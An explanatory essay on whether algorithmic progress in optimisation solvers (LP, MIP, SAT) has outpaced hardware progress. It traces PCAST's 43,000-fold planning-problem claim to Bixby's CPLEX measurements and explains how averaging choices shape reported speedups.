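# Has algorithmic progress outpaced Moore's law? The evidence and the effect of selected examples

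## What is being compared: faster machines and better algorithms

Computers today solve most problems far faster than computers did in 1990. Part of the gain comes from hardware progress, meaning that machines run a given program faster. The rest comes from algorithmic progress, meaning that a given result takes less computation on the same machine. An often-repeated claim is that algorithms contributed more. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas the gains from algorithms "have vastly exceeded even the dramatic performance gains due to increased processor speed". Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that the council relied on data about a single kind of program, the linear solver. The 43-million-fold speedup usually cited with the claim also comes from one linear programming example.

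### The same answer with less work

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing the answer to a problem from its data. Two algorithms can give the same answer but differ enormously in how many steps they take.

Suppose a program has to find one name in a list of 16. If the names are in no particular order, the program can only check them one by one, and in the worst case it checks all 16. If they are in alphabetical order, it can look at the middle name, discard the half of the list that cannot contain the target, and repeat. This cuts the candidates from 16 to eight, then four, two and one, so the search takes about four steps instead of 16. The reduction is only twofold for four names (two steps instead of four), but about 50,000-fold for a million names (about 20 steps instead of a million).

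A processor twice as fast would have halved the time of both searches, whatever the length of the list. As a reader commented on a blog post by Cook, hardware speeds up all methods more or less uniformly, while the gain from an algorithm depends on the size of the problem. A later section covers asymptotic complexity, which describes how an algorithm's work grows with problem size. The better method also requires a sorted list, and sorting takes more work than one search, so the method saves time overall only if the program searches the same list many times.

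### Three kinds of problem: LP, MIP and SAT

Much of the evidence on algorithmic progress comes from three classes of problem for which people have written and improved general-purpose programs, called solvers, over decades. An instance is one concrete problem with its data.

Linear programming (LP) means finding the best value of a linear objective under linear constraints. For example, a carpenter has 24 hours and 6 boards a week and wants to earn the most profit by making *x* tables and *y* shelves. A table earns 5 units of profit and takes 6 hours and 1 board. A shelf earns 4 units and takes 4 hours and 2 boards.

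```
maximise    5x + 4y
subject to  6x + 4y ≤ 24    (hours)
             x + 2y ≤ 6     (boards)
             x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0
```

The best plan is *x* = 3 and *y* = 1.5, with a profit of 21. Real problems have the same form but can be much larger. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) mentions one with more than 200 million variables. Companies use LP and related methods for planning and scheduling in manufacturing, transport, energy and finance, according to HEP Journals' *An Overview of Mathematical Programming Solvers* (2026).

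The LP answer includes half a shelf, which can't be sold. Mixed-integer programming (MIP, or MILP in some papers) is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. Rounding the LP answer down to 3 tables and 1 shelf gives a profit of 19, but 4 tables and no shelves give 20. To find the better plan, a solver starts from the LP answer and splits the problem into two branches, one with *y* ≤ 1 and one with *y* ≥ 2. The *y* ≥ 2 branch has a best value of 18. The other branch has an LP optimum of about 20.7, but with a fractional number of tables, so the solver splits it into *x* ≤ 3 (best value 19) and *x* ≥ 4 (best value 20). The plan worth 20 uses whole numbers and no remaining branch can beat it, so the search ends after five LPs, or nodes.

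A large instance can produce an enormous number of nodes, and most of the ingenuity in a MIP solver goes into avoiding them. Cutting planes are extra constraints that remove fractional answers but no whole-number ones. Presolving simplifies the instance before the search begins, and heuristics look for good whole-number answers early so that the solver can discard branches sooner. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey that covers these techniques, attributes solvers' progress to decades of small improvements across all of them rather than to any single one.

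SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula "(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *b*) and (not *b* or *c*)" is satisfiable because it is true when *b* and *c* are both true. A formula with *n* variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so trying them all is already infeasible with 100 variables.

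### Speedup factors and doubling times

The speedup factor is the old running time divided by the new running time on the same problem. A solver that took an hour and now takes 36 seconds has a speedup factor of 100. Factors from independent sources multiply, so a program that does a tenth of the work on a machine 20 times as fast finishes in 1/200 of the time.

To compare factors over different periods, one converts them into a doubling time:

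doubling time = period ÷ log₂(speedup factor)

A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, so a hundredfold gain over ten years means a doubling about every 18 months. The conversion also runs backwards. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that commercial MIP solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. That is 19.4 doublings, or a total factor of nearly 700,000. (The paper calls MIP a subset of linear programming. Strictly it is the other way round, since an LP is a MIP in which no variable has to be whole.)

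Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms improve in large, infrequent jumps, while hardware improved smoothly. A doubling time suggests steady growth, so it is usually misleading for a single algorithm. If one discovery makes a method a thousand times faster, the doubling time is one year when measured over a ten-year window and two years over a twenty-year window. The MIP trend looks smooth partly because it pools 1,892 problems of varying difficulty.

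### Why speedups call for a geometric mean

Pooling is also difficult because speedups on different instances can differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Koch and colleagues list nine selected MIP instances that they solved with old solvers on an old machine and with new solvers on a new one. The speedups run from 33 to 43,725. Their ordinary average is about 6,800, although seven of the nine fall well below it. The geometric mean, which is the ninth root of the product of the nine factors, is about 565. Without the largest value, the ordinary average drops to about 2,200 and the geometric mean to about 330.

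The geometric mean resists extreme values, but a stronger reason to use it is that the result does not depend on which solver is the reference. Suppose a new solver is ten times faster than the old one on one instance and ten times slower on another. Dividing old time by new gives speedup factors of 10 and 0.1, with an arithmetic mean of 5.05, so the new solver appears about five times faster. Dividing new time by old gives 0.1 and 10, which have the same mean, so the old solver appears about five times faster. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. *How not to lie with statistics*, an article on benchmark results, recommends it for ratios of this kind, and the textbook passage *Choosing the Right Mean* gives the same reason for using it to compare machines.

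The geometric mean does not predict how long a whole batch of work will take, because halving a two-second run affects it as much as halving a two-hour run. Koch and colleagues use a shifted version, which adds a constant to each value before averaging and subtracts it from the result, so that tiny values carry less weight.

### Three measures of hardware

People who compare algorithms with "Moore's law" may have any of three quantities in mind.

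Strictly speaking, Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that it would double every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. According to the encyclopedia article *Moore's law*, the often-quoted figure of 18 months comes from his Intel colleague David House, who was talking about chip performance. Doubling every two years means growth of 41% a year and roughly a thousandfold over two decades. Intel's processors began to fall behind that rate around 2000, and by 2018 the gap was about fifteenfold. According to Gai's *Is Moore's law dead?*, the slowdown affected general-purpose processors, while some other devices still kept pace.

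Single-processor speed is distinct from transistor count and is usually measured by SPECint, a score based on a fixed suite of programs that work mainly with whole numbers (12 programs in the 2000 edition). According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), this score rose by more than 50% a year until about 2004, or about a hundredfold in ten years. Growth then fell to about 23% a year, later to 12%, and by the late 2010s to around 3%. Single processors therefore improved faster than Moore's two-year doubling until about 2004, and more slowly than transistor counts grew after that.

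Clock speeds stalled because of heat. Smaller transistors switch faster, and for decades each one also used proportionally less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling. Chip makers could therefore raise the clock frequency with each generation. Once power per transistor stopped falling proportionally, higher frequencies required more power than was economical. Manufacturers kept adding transistors but used many of them for additional processor cores. Extra cores help only when a program can divide its work among them. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, no number of cores will make the program more than ten times faster. Gai notes that people often confuse this slowdown in single applications with the end of Moore's law.

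Computation per dollar can rise while single-processor speed stands still, because a buyer may get more processors for the same price. The National Research Council reports that cost per unit of performance fell with each generation of machine, from mainframes through minicomputers and workstations to personal computers. Cheaper transistors drove much of this decline, but lecture slides by Hennessy (2020) show that the fall in cost per transistor has been slowing. Any growth rate for computation per dollar depends on whether the price covers the chip, the whole machine, or the electricity as well, and on the work the machine does.

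A much larger published figure shows how much the choice of hardware measure matters. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, multiplies a software speedup of 780,000 for MIP solvers between 1991 and 2015 by a hardware speedup of about 570,000 between 1993 and 2015, for a total of 450 billion. Single processors would have become only about 25,000 times faster in those 22 years even if they had kept up their pre-2004 pace of a hundredfold per decade. The hardware figure probably describes machines with ever more processors, in which case a solver would get the full benefit only if it could keep all of them busy.

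Koch and colleagues measured the hardware factor by running the same old LP code on a Pentium III of the early 2000s and on a modern desktop processor. Over 33 instances, the modern processor was on average 21 times as fast, with a range from 16 to nearly 47. A second test with a different method gave a factor of about 20.

### Old and new software on old and new machines

That test held the software fixed and changed the machine. A full comparison has four cells. Here is one with invented running times:

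| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Old software** | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds |
| **New software** | 200 seconds | 10 seconds |

Each row compares the two machines running the same software, and shows a hardware speedup of tenfold for the old program and twentyfold for the new one. Each column compares the two programs on the same machine, and shows an algorithmic speedup of fivefold on the old machine and tenfold on the new one. The total speedup from the top left to the bottom right is 100-fold. The other diagonal is the time-leap comparison, which compares new software on the old machine with old software on the new machine. In this example, the old software on the new machine is faster, taking 100 seconds rather than 200.

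The total speedup of 100 can be divided between hardware and algorithms in two ways. If we replace the machine first, hardware and software each contribute a factor of 10. If we replace the software first, software contributes a factor of 5 and hardware a factor of 20. Both calculations are correct, but they agree only when the new machine speeds up old and new software equally, and in practice it often does not. Old programs written for a single processor gain almost nothing from extra cores, and they cannot use the newer instructions or larger memory of a modern chip.

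In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested old and new SAT solvers on machines from both 1999 and 2019, using a set of 200 instances. On average, the old solvers finished 26.3% of the instances within the time limit on the old machine and 40.0% on the new one, while the new solvers finished 46.8% and 95.5%. Twenty years of hardware progress thus added about 14 percentage points for the old solvers and 49 for the new. Fichte and colleagues caution that nobody can entirely separate the two kinds of progress, since programmers tune algorithms to the machines they have.

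Often one combination of machine and algorithm cannot be tested. Koch and colleagues could not run the new LP and MIP solvers on their old machine, so they measured algorithmic progress only on the new one. Over about two decades, the solvers sped up by a factor of 9 for LP and 50 for MIP, on instances that both generations of solver could finish. Hardware sped up by a measured factor of 20, so algorithms improved more than hardware for MIP but less for LP. Both algorithmic gains were smaller than the thousandfold growth in transistors that Moore's law projects for the same period. An answer to whether algorithms have outpaced Moore's law must therefore state by what factor algorithms cut the computation, for which problems, over which years, and against which measure of hardware.

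## The 82-year planning problem and other showcase examples

The 43-million-fold speedup became famous through a one-page box in *Designing a Digital Future*, a December 2010 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). According to the box, a production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988, with the computers and linear-programming algorithms of the day, but took about one minute in 2003. PCAST attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms. It credited the example to Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher at the Konrad-Zuse-Zentrum in Berlin. The factor of 43,000 was measured in a test on a single machine, but the 82 years appears to have been calculated by multiplication.

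### Thirty days on a Pentium 4

The test was the work of Robert Bixby, who founded CPLEX and later Gurobi, two commercial solvers for LP and MIP. As Bixby (2017) recounts in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, the problem was a production-planning LP with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. On 13 November 2002, in Houston, the first version of CPLEX began to solve it on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. Bixby's slides follow the run by date and place, from Berlin on day 8 to Dagstuhl on day 15 and Amsterdam on day 19, until it finished after 29.8 days. Two later versions solved the same problem on the same kind of machine:

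| Version of CPLEX | Running time | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | 1 |
| 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| 9.0 (2003) | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

The hardware is the same in all three rows, so the factor of 43,500 measures only software improvements, including any tuning of the newer versions to this kind of machine.

In an earlier version of the slides, Bixby (2015) identified the algorithm as the primal simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. The constraints of an LP enclose a region with flat sides, and if a best solution exists, at least one corner is a best solution. The simplex method starts at one corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. In the carpenter's problem, it can start with no tables and no shelves (profit 0), move to 4 tables (profit 20), and then to 3 tables and 1.5 shelves (profit 21),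 where it stops.

A large LP has an enormous number of corners, and the solver must solve systems of linear equations every time it moves to a new one. Its speed therefore depends heavily on how it picks the next corner and how well it exploits the fact that most coefficients are zero. Cook attributes many of the speedups in optimisation to better numerical linear algebra, which handles those equations. If Bixby's remark covers all three versions, as it seems to, the entire gain came from better ways of carrying out a method that was already 41 years old in 1988.

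### How 30 days became 82 years

PCAST's figures follow from Bixby's if one assumes that the Pentium 4 was 1,000 times as fast as a computer of 1988:

```
29.8 days × 1,000 = 29,800 days ≈ 82 years
43,500 × 1,000    = 43.5 million
```

An 82-year run that began in 1988 would end in 2070, so the figure must be an estimate. Both products match PCAST's numbers so closely that those numbers are unlikely to have a different origin. The same assumption gives about 16 hours for CPLEX 9.0 on the 1988 machine, so in a time-leap comparison the new software on the old machine would be about 44 times as fast as the old software on the new machine.

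Grötschel had combined factors in this way before. In the talk *OR on OR*, Grötschel (2004) presented Bixby's estimates of LP progress between 1988 and 2000, which were 2,360-fold for algorithms and 800-fold for machines, or about 1.9 million-fold together. The machine factor compared a Sun 3/50 workstation with a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4. Scaled to 2.0 GHz, the speed of Bixby's test machine, it becomes about 940, which rounds to 1,000. *Mathematics of Infrastructure Planning (ADM III)*, a later lecture by Borndörfer and Grötschel (2012), updates the estimate to cover 1988 to 2004. It multiplies 3,300 for algorithms by 1,600 for machines to get 5.3 million, enough to reduce two months of computing to one second.

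A slide from Grötschel's 2009 talk, the obvious place to look for the 82-year figure, seems to have shown 29.8 days instead. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace's 2013 survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the slide and calculates from it that solving the planning problem became 2 times faster per year from 1988 to 1997 and 2.1 times faster per year from 1997 to 2003. Those rates match Bixby's times on a single machine, which improved by a factor of 480 over the first nine years and a further 91 over the next six. If the slide had included a thousandfold hardware gain, the average rate over the 15 years would have been about 3.2 per year. It remains unconfirmed whether Grötschel mentioned the 82 years elsewhere in the talk, and whether he or PCAST did the multiplication.

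The result also depends heavily on which computer is used to represent 1988. Grötschel's 2004 slides include a table of machine speeds based on Bixby's 2002 paper *Solving Real-World Linear Programs*. In that table, a Compaq server roughly as fast as the Pentium 4 is 900 times as fast as the Sun 3/50, 400 times as fast as a PC with an Intel 386 processor, 45 times as fast as an IBM 3090 mainframe, and only 10 times as fast as a Cray X-MP supercomputer. All four older machines date from the 1980s. With a factor of 10 in place of 1,000, the 82 years shrinks to about ten months and the total speedup to 435,000, while the algorithmic factor stays the same.

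Multiplying by processor speed also assumes that the problem would have fit in the old machine's memory. Storing one eight-byte number for each variable takes almost 13 megabytes, and a Sun 3/50 had 4 megabytes of memory. The program would have had to keep moving data to and from disk, which is about a million times slower than memory, according to a comment on Cook's blog post. An attempt on a workstation in 1988 would probably have failed or taken much longer than 82 years.

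### An unusual case even among LPs

The planning problem gained far more from algorithms than LPs did on average. Bixby estimates that algorithms improved LPs overall by a factor of 3,300 from 1988 to 2004, about a thirteenth of the planning problem's 43,500. He estimates a factor of 1,600 from machines, so the gain from algorithms was about twice the gain from machines, compared with 43 times in PCAST's example.

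Problem size explains part of the difference. Lustig's *Progress in Linear and Integer Programming and Emergence of Constraint Programming* compared CPLEX 1.0 with the 2002 version on a family of military airlift problems. The 2002 version solved the smallest problem, with about 3,000 constraints, 4 times faster, and the largest, with about 115,000, 1,695 times faster. Bixby's planning problem had more than three times as many constraints as the largest of these.

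Few people in 1988 would have tried to solve a problem as large as Bixby's. He recalls that in the mid-1980s an airline LP with 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables was considered "unsolvable", and the planning problem has about 90 times as many constraints. His test is therefore good evidence of what newer software made possible, but weaker evidence of how much time the software saved on problems that companies were already solving in 1988.

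The start and end dates matter too. CPLEX 1.0 seems to have been a good program for its time, even though it was a first release and, according to Gurobi (2022), grew out of a classroom program that Bixby began in 1983. Grötschel rated it in his 2004 slides as 4.7 times as fast as XMP, an older LP code. The end date is more of a problem, because the 15 years in PCAST's example happen to cover the period of fast progress and stop just before it ended. Bixby warned in both versions of his slides that LP algorithms had made little progress since 2004, and Koch and colleagues later measured a ninefold gain over about two decades, which is also slow by comparison.

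### How the claim spread

PCAST worded its claim fairly carefully, limiting it with the words "in many areas". It conceded that progress in speech recognition, translation, chess and logistics planning was hard to quantify, because the programs had improved in quality as much as in speed. It gave figures only for numerical algorithms, citing the planning problem as "just one example" and then Grötschel's estimate of a roughly 30,000-fold gain for MIP. Both figures come from mathematical optimisation, so they do little to support a claim about many areas. The title of the box, "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law", leaves out the qualification.

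Later accounts soon dropped most of the context. On 24 December 2010 a contributor to Slashdot's *Progress In Algorithms Beats Moore's Law* (2010), who had seen the report on a blog about algorithmic game theory, summarised it as a 1,000-fold gain from hardware and a 43,000-fold gain from algorithms over 15 years, without mentioning that both numbers described a single planning problem. The Atlantic Council's policy brief *A World Run on Algorithms* (2013) likewise presented the measurement of one LP as a fact about algorithms in general: "algorithm performance improved by an astounding 43,000-fold".

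Other writers kept more of the detail. Steve Lohr wrote in the *New York Times* in March 2011 that the figures came from a benchmark production-planning task. insideHPC's *When Better Code Beats Moore's Law* excerpts his article. Cook quoted the whole passage on his blog in 2015. Sherry and Thompson omitted "in many areas" when they quoted PCAST in a draft of their paper, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, but restored the phrase in the published version.

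Readers also objected to the claim. In 2012 someone asked on a question-and-answer site for sceptics whether it was true (*Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware*). The person who replied called the popular version a misquote and said the passage was "far less exciting" in context. A reader of StorageMojo's *Will algorithms leap Moore's wall* (2011) complained that web applications gained nothing from better algorithms and that database algorithms had hardly changed. The reader offered no measurements, and "nothing" is surely too strong, but PCAST had no figures for that kind of software either.

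The futurist Ray Kurzweil also cited the example, and participants in an online forum argued about whether he should have. One conceded that a 43,000-fold gain was not typical of algorithms research, since sorting had seen nothing like it since the 1960s. But the same participant objected to calling the example "very narrow", because companies in every industry use LP and much present-day wealth depends on it. Another replied that LP had improved greatly overall, but that Kurzweil had picked the application with the largest speedup.

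The two sides were mostly answering different questions. LP's importance to industry is a good reason to care how fast LP solvers improve. Sorting is a poor comparison in one respect, since computer scientists found methods with the best possible growth rate early on, which left little to gain. But wide use doesn't make 43,000 a typical speedup, even for LP, where Bixby's own overall estimate is 3,300. Kurzweil also wasn't the first to select the example, since PCAST had already printed it as its only worked case.

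### What PCAST wanted to show

PCAST's report reviewed federal spending on computing research, a programme that involved 14 agencies and $4.3 billion, according to the Computing Research Association's *PCAST Finds IT R&D Critical to U.S. Competitiveness* (2011). PCAST recommended that the government invest more in basic research. William Gropp, who served on the working committee that helped draft the report, wrote in *High-performance computing in the PCAST Report* (2011) that it "urges broad and sustained support for research". Lazowska, Graham and Shaw (2011) begin *Designing a Digital Future*, an article with the same title as the report, by asking why the federal government should invest in computing research.

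The box on algorithms appears in a section on high-performance computing, where PCAST warned against letting purchases of the current generation of supercomputers "crowd out" basic research into hardware, algorithms and software. The box supports that advice with an example in which algorithms contributed 43 times as much as processors. A ratio of two to one would also have supported the advice, but it would have been less memorable.

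This is a reason to expect an unusually large gain, but not to doubt Bixby's measurement, which he made years earlier and for a different audience. Grace judged that the planning problem "was very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups", and the comparison with other LPs supports her judgment.

### Fusion codes and spin models

*A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, a 2004 US report by David Keyes and colleagues, contains two similar examples from physics. Grace, who reproduced both, thought Keyes and colleagues had probably selected them to display progress.

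The first example concerns simulations of magnetic fusion, in which researchers calculate how a hot, electrically charged gas behaves when magnetic fields confine it. A chart in the report tracks the "effective" speed of these simulations, which counts software improvements as if they were faster machines. A method that needs a tenth of the arithmetic, for example, counts as a tenfold faster computer. The chart shows exponential growth, and by Grace's reading, hardware and other improvements contributed about equally to it. She noted that the chart comes with little explanation, so it is hard to tell how its makers separated the two. Taken at face value, it shows that algorithms improved about as fast as hardware over the period, but not faster.

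The second example, the simulation of spin models, shows a much larger effect. A spin model represents a magnetic material as a grid of tiny magnets, called spins, that tend to line up with their neighbours. Physicists study these models with Monte Carlo algorithms, which change the spins at random according to fixed probabilities and average over many of the resulting arrangements. Keyes and colleagues wrote that faster computers alone would have sped up these simulations by a factor of a thousand between 1970 and 1995, and that theory and better algorithms added another factor of ten million. The combined speedup is ten billion. The corresponding doubling times are about 2.5 years for hardware and 13 months for algorithms.

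A gain of this size is plausible for some spin simulations. The simplest algorithm considers one spin at a time. Near the critical temperature, where the material is about to become magnetic, the spins form large aligned patches, which this algorithm breaks up very slowly. The number of passes over the grid it needs to reach an independent arrangement grows roughly with the square of the grid's width, so a grid 100 times as wide needs about 10,000 times as many passes. In the late 1980s, physicists introduced cluster algorithms, which flip whole patches at once and avoid most of this slowdown. Their advantage is much smaller far from the critical temperature, where the patches are small.

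The factor of ten million therefore probably applies to large grids near the critical temperature, and a physicist with a small grid or a different temperature would have gained much less. The LP example has the same weakness, since its speedup also depends on problem size. Grace classed the spin figure as anecdotal, and it lacks a record like the one Bixby kept for his planning problem, which names the machine and the software versions and gives a running time for each version.

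### What one case can establish

In the three examples, the ratio of algorithmic to hardware gains is about 1 for fusion, 43 for the planning problem and 10,000 for spin models. These ratios differ so widely that there is no point asking which is the correct rate of algorithmic progress. Each example shows only that a gain of a certain size is possible. Bixby's run shows this convincingly, since 15 years of work on the same basic method cut a month of computing to a minute on one machine. Software improvements therefore need not be minor compared with faster chips.

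Learning how common such gains are also requires data on problems that nobody chose as showcase examples, including those on which algorithms barely improved. Grace recommends relying more on problems that researchers singled out before they knew how much progress there would be. Solver developers can come closer to that standard than PCAST did by running old and new versions of their solvers on hundreds or thousands of problems and reporting all the results.

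## Old and new optimisation solvers run on the same machine

Anyone with a copy of an old solver can run it and its successor on the same modern machine, on as many instances as time allows. Developers of optimisation software have done this repeatedly since about 2000, and their averages for algorithmic progress range from 2.3-fold to 1.3-million-fold. Much of the spread arises because the studies cover different problems and periods. But two studies that compared the same two versions of CPLEX on similar collections of instances reported averages of 67.9-fold and 29,530-fold.

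### How LP solvers became faster

LP programs already differed widely in efficiency by the mid-1980s. In a 1986 test, LINDO, a program for the IBM PC, took on average 166 times as long as IBM's mainframe code MPSX/370. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, estimates that the mainframe was only about 15 times as fast as the PC, so the remaining factor of about 11 came from software. Yet he recalls a general feeling at the time that the simplex method, after nearly 40 years of work, would see no more significant improvements.

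Attitudes changed after 1984, when Narendra Karmarkar published a fast LP method that did not move from corner to corner. It led to barrier methods, which move through the interior of the region enclosed by the constraints. A barrier method adds to the objective a penalty that grows without limit near the boundary. It finds a good point under that penalty, weakens the penalty and repeats, so the points approach the optimum. Most solvers then run a "crossover" step, which moves the answer to an exact corner.

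A barrier method needs few steps, but in each one it must solve a huge system of equations. Koch and colleagues describe an LP called zib03, with 29 million variables, that took a barrier code 139 days to solve in 2009. One step took 56 hours, so the run needed only about 60 steps. A modern code later solved the same LP in 16.5 hours on a machine with 88 cores and ample memory. This 200-fold speedup combines hardware and software gains.

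Competition from barrier methods revived work on the simplex method too. The primal simplex method, which Bixby ran on his planning problem, visits only corners that satisfy every constraint. The dual simplex method starts from a point that breaks some constraints and so has too high a profit, then repairs the violations one by one while giving up as little profit as possible.

This is especially useful when a solver adds a constraint to an LP it has already solved, as it does constantly in a MIP search. The LP optimum of the carpenter's problem was 3 tables and 1.5 shelves. If the solver adds *y* ≤ 1, that plan violates only the new constraint. One dual step moves the plan along the limit on hours to the new optimum of 3⅓ tables and 1 shelf, with a profit of about 20.7. The dual method dates from 1954, but commercial codes used it almost exclusively for such repairs until around 1990, when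 developers turned it into a general-purpose LP method with better rules for choosing which violation to repair first.

All these methods also gained from better handling of zeros. The largest LP that fitted on Bixby's test machine in 1999 had 1 million constraints and almost 1.7 million variables. A full table of its coefficients would have had about 1.7 trillion entries, but only 3.4 million, or one in 500,000, were nonzero. A program that stores and processes only the nonzero entries does far less work, and the saving grows with the size of the LP. Presolving reduces the work further by first removing redundant constraints and variables.

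Bixby estimated a 3,300-fold gain for LP between 1988 and 2004. To get this figure, he ran the primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier methods on each instance and kept the fastest time. Primal simplex, the source of the 43,500-fold gain on the planning problem, is now rarely the fastest of the three.

### The 1998 jump in MIP

MIP solvers progressed much less evenly. By the early 1970s, commercial codes used branch and bound, the branching search shown earlier on the carpenter's problem. The procedure stayed essentially the same in commercial software until the late 1990s. Bixby writes that the codes became faster in those years only because machines and LP methods did.

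Mathematicians had meanwhile developed much better techniques, above all cutting planes. The carpenter's problem shows how a cut works. Halving the limit on hours gives 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 12, and adding the limit on boards, *x* + 2*y* ≤ 6, gives 4*x* + 4*y* ≤ 18, or *x* + *y* ≤ 4.5. But the carpenter can only make whole tables and shelves, so their total cannot exceed 4. The new constraint *x* + *y* ≤ 4 excludes the fractional plan of 3 tables and 1.5 shelves without excluding any whole-number plan. The best LP answer then becomes 4 tables and no shelves, which is also the best whole-number plan. With this cut the solver needs two LPs and no branching, compared with five LPs before.

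Presolving can tighten a problem in a similar way. Suppose a factory has three machines that can each make up to 10 units, and let *y* be 1 if the factory is open and 0 if it is closed. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the machines' outputs, one could write the rule that a closed factory makes nothing as *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≤ 30*y*. An LP solution could then have the first machine at full capacity with *y* at only 1/3. If the solver replaces the rule with three separate ones, *x*₁ ≤ 10*y* and so on, the same output forces *y* to be 1. Both versions allow the same whole-number plans, but the second leaves far fewer fractional answers to search through.

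For some instances, no faster machine can replace such reasoning. Bixby describes a customer's problem with only 51 variables on which a solver had made no progress after 1.4 days and 32 million nodes. He illustrates the difficulty with a smaller problem, which is to maximise *x* + *y* subject to 2*x* + 2*y* ≤ 1, where *x* and *y* are whole numbers with no upper or lower limit. The best value is 0, since *x* + *y* must be a whole number no larger than 0.5. Branch and bound alone never proves this, because however often it splits the range of *x* or *y*, some branch still has an LP answer of 0.5. A presolver that divides the constraint by 2 and rounds the right-hand side down to 0 proves it at once.

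In experiments in 1983 and 1987, researchers added cutting planes and presolving to commercial codes and solved real problems that had seemed out of reach, but vendors left the techniques out of their products for another decade. In 1998 the developers of CPLEX systematically reviewed about thirty years of published theory and built as much of it as they could into version 6.5. They also added heuristics, 12 of which were tried at the start of the search. On identical machines, version 6.5 was on average more than 10 times as fast as version 6.0. The next largest gain between successive versions was a factor of about 5.5 in 1994, when the dual simplex method matured.

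One scheduling problem illustrates the combined effect. CPLEX 5.0, from 1997, examined 489,870 nodes to solve it, and CPLEX 11.0, from 2007, examined 12. Node counts do not depend on machine speed, but a node takes longer to process when the solver looks for cuts in it.

The jump also makes algorithmic progress hard to date. The tenfold gain reached customers all at once in 1998, but researchers had developed the techniques behind it over about thirty years.

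### Averages for successive versions of CPLEX

Most of the early studies followed one vendor's solver, CPLEX. In *Solving Real-World Linear Programs*, Bixby (2002) reviewed LP software since 1987. As Koch and colleagues quote him, he found that machines and algorithms had each made solving LPs three orders of magnitude faster, so an LP that once took a year now took less than 30 seconds. By those figures, algorithms had improved about as much as hardware.

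The gains varied over the period. From 1997 to 2001, the geometric mean speedup from LP algorithms was only 2.3 across 677 instances. Single processors were improving by more than 50% a year and became about five times as fast in those four years, so hardware contributed more than algorithms for a typical instance. For LPs with more than 500,000 constraints, however, the algorithmic speedup was over 20, which exceeded the hardware gain.

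MIP gained more in the late 1990s. Bixby and his co-workers compared CPLEX 5.0 with version 8.0, from 2002, on 758 instances and found a geometric mean speedup of about 12. On the instances that took the old version more than 27 hours, the average speedup was 528. Since the comparison spans the 1998 jump, it is a poor guide to the pace in a normal year. Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling compared version 8.0 with version 12.5, from 2012, on 2,928 instances and measured a speedup of 4.71. Speed therefore doubled every four and a half years, although the average speedup reached 78.6 on instances that were hard for version 8.0.

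The 4.71 figure is probably too low. Version 8.0 reached the limit of 10,000 seconds on 732 instances, a quarter of the total, while version 12.5 reached it on only 87. An old run stopped at the limit might have needed 20,000 seconds or ten million, but the average counts it as 10,000 either way. Two other studies, covering 1991 to 2007, show how much this matters.

### Why 29,530 and 67.9 describe the same solver

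In late 2007 Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, from version 1.2 of 1991 to version 11.0, on identical machines. He used a library of real problems that he and others had collected from universities and companies over almost twenty years, and limited each run to 30,000 seconds. He reported a speedup factor of "over 29,000", which his later slides gave as 29,530. Andrea Lodi compared versions 1.2 and 11.0 on 1,734 instances and, according to Koch and colleagues, reported a geometric mean speedup of 67.9.

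Bixby did not obtain his factor by comparing version 1.2 with version 11.0. He compared each version with the next, in these steps:

1. Keep the instances that at least one of the two versions solved within the limit.
2. Divide the older version's time by the newer one's, counting an unfinished run as 30,000 seconds.
3. Take the geometric mean of these ratios.
4. Multiply the means for all eleven pairs of versions.

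In Bixby's procedure, the set of instances changes from one pair of versions to the next. An instance that neither version can solve is left out of that comparison and returns once a later version solves it. Multiplying the geometric means from the eleven comparisons can therefore give a different answer from one direct comparison, although the two would match exactly if the set stayed the same.

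A small invented example shows the effect. Three versions of a solver attempt two instances with a limit of 1,000 seconds:

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy instance** | 100 seconds | 10 seconds | 1 second |
| **Hard instance** | unfinished | unfinished | 10 seconds |

Only the easy instance counts between A and B, with a speedup of 10. Both instances count between B and C, with speedups of 10 and at least 100, the second of which is recorded as 100. Their geometric mean is about 32, so the linked total is about 320. In a direct comparison of A with C, the recorded speedup is 100 for each instance, so the average is also 100. The linked total is larger because the first comparison leaves out the hard instance, which would have counted as no progress. Leaving it out is equivalent to assuming that B improved on the hard instance as much as on the easy one.

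The result for the real data depends heavily on this assumption. CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15.0% of 1,852 instances within 30,000 seconds, while version 11.0 solved 67.1%. A direct comparison with that limit could not have produced a speedup near 29,530. Even if version 1.2 had used the full limit on every instance, version 11.0 would have had to average about one second per instance to reach that speedup, and it failed to finish a third of them.

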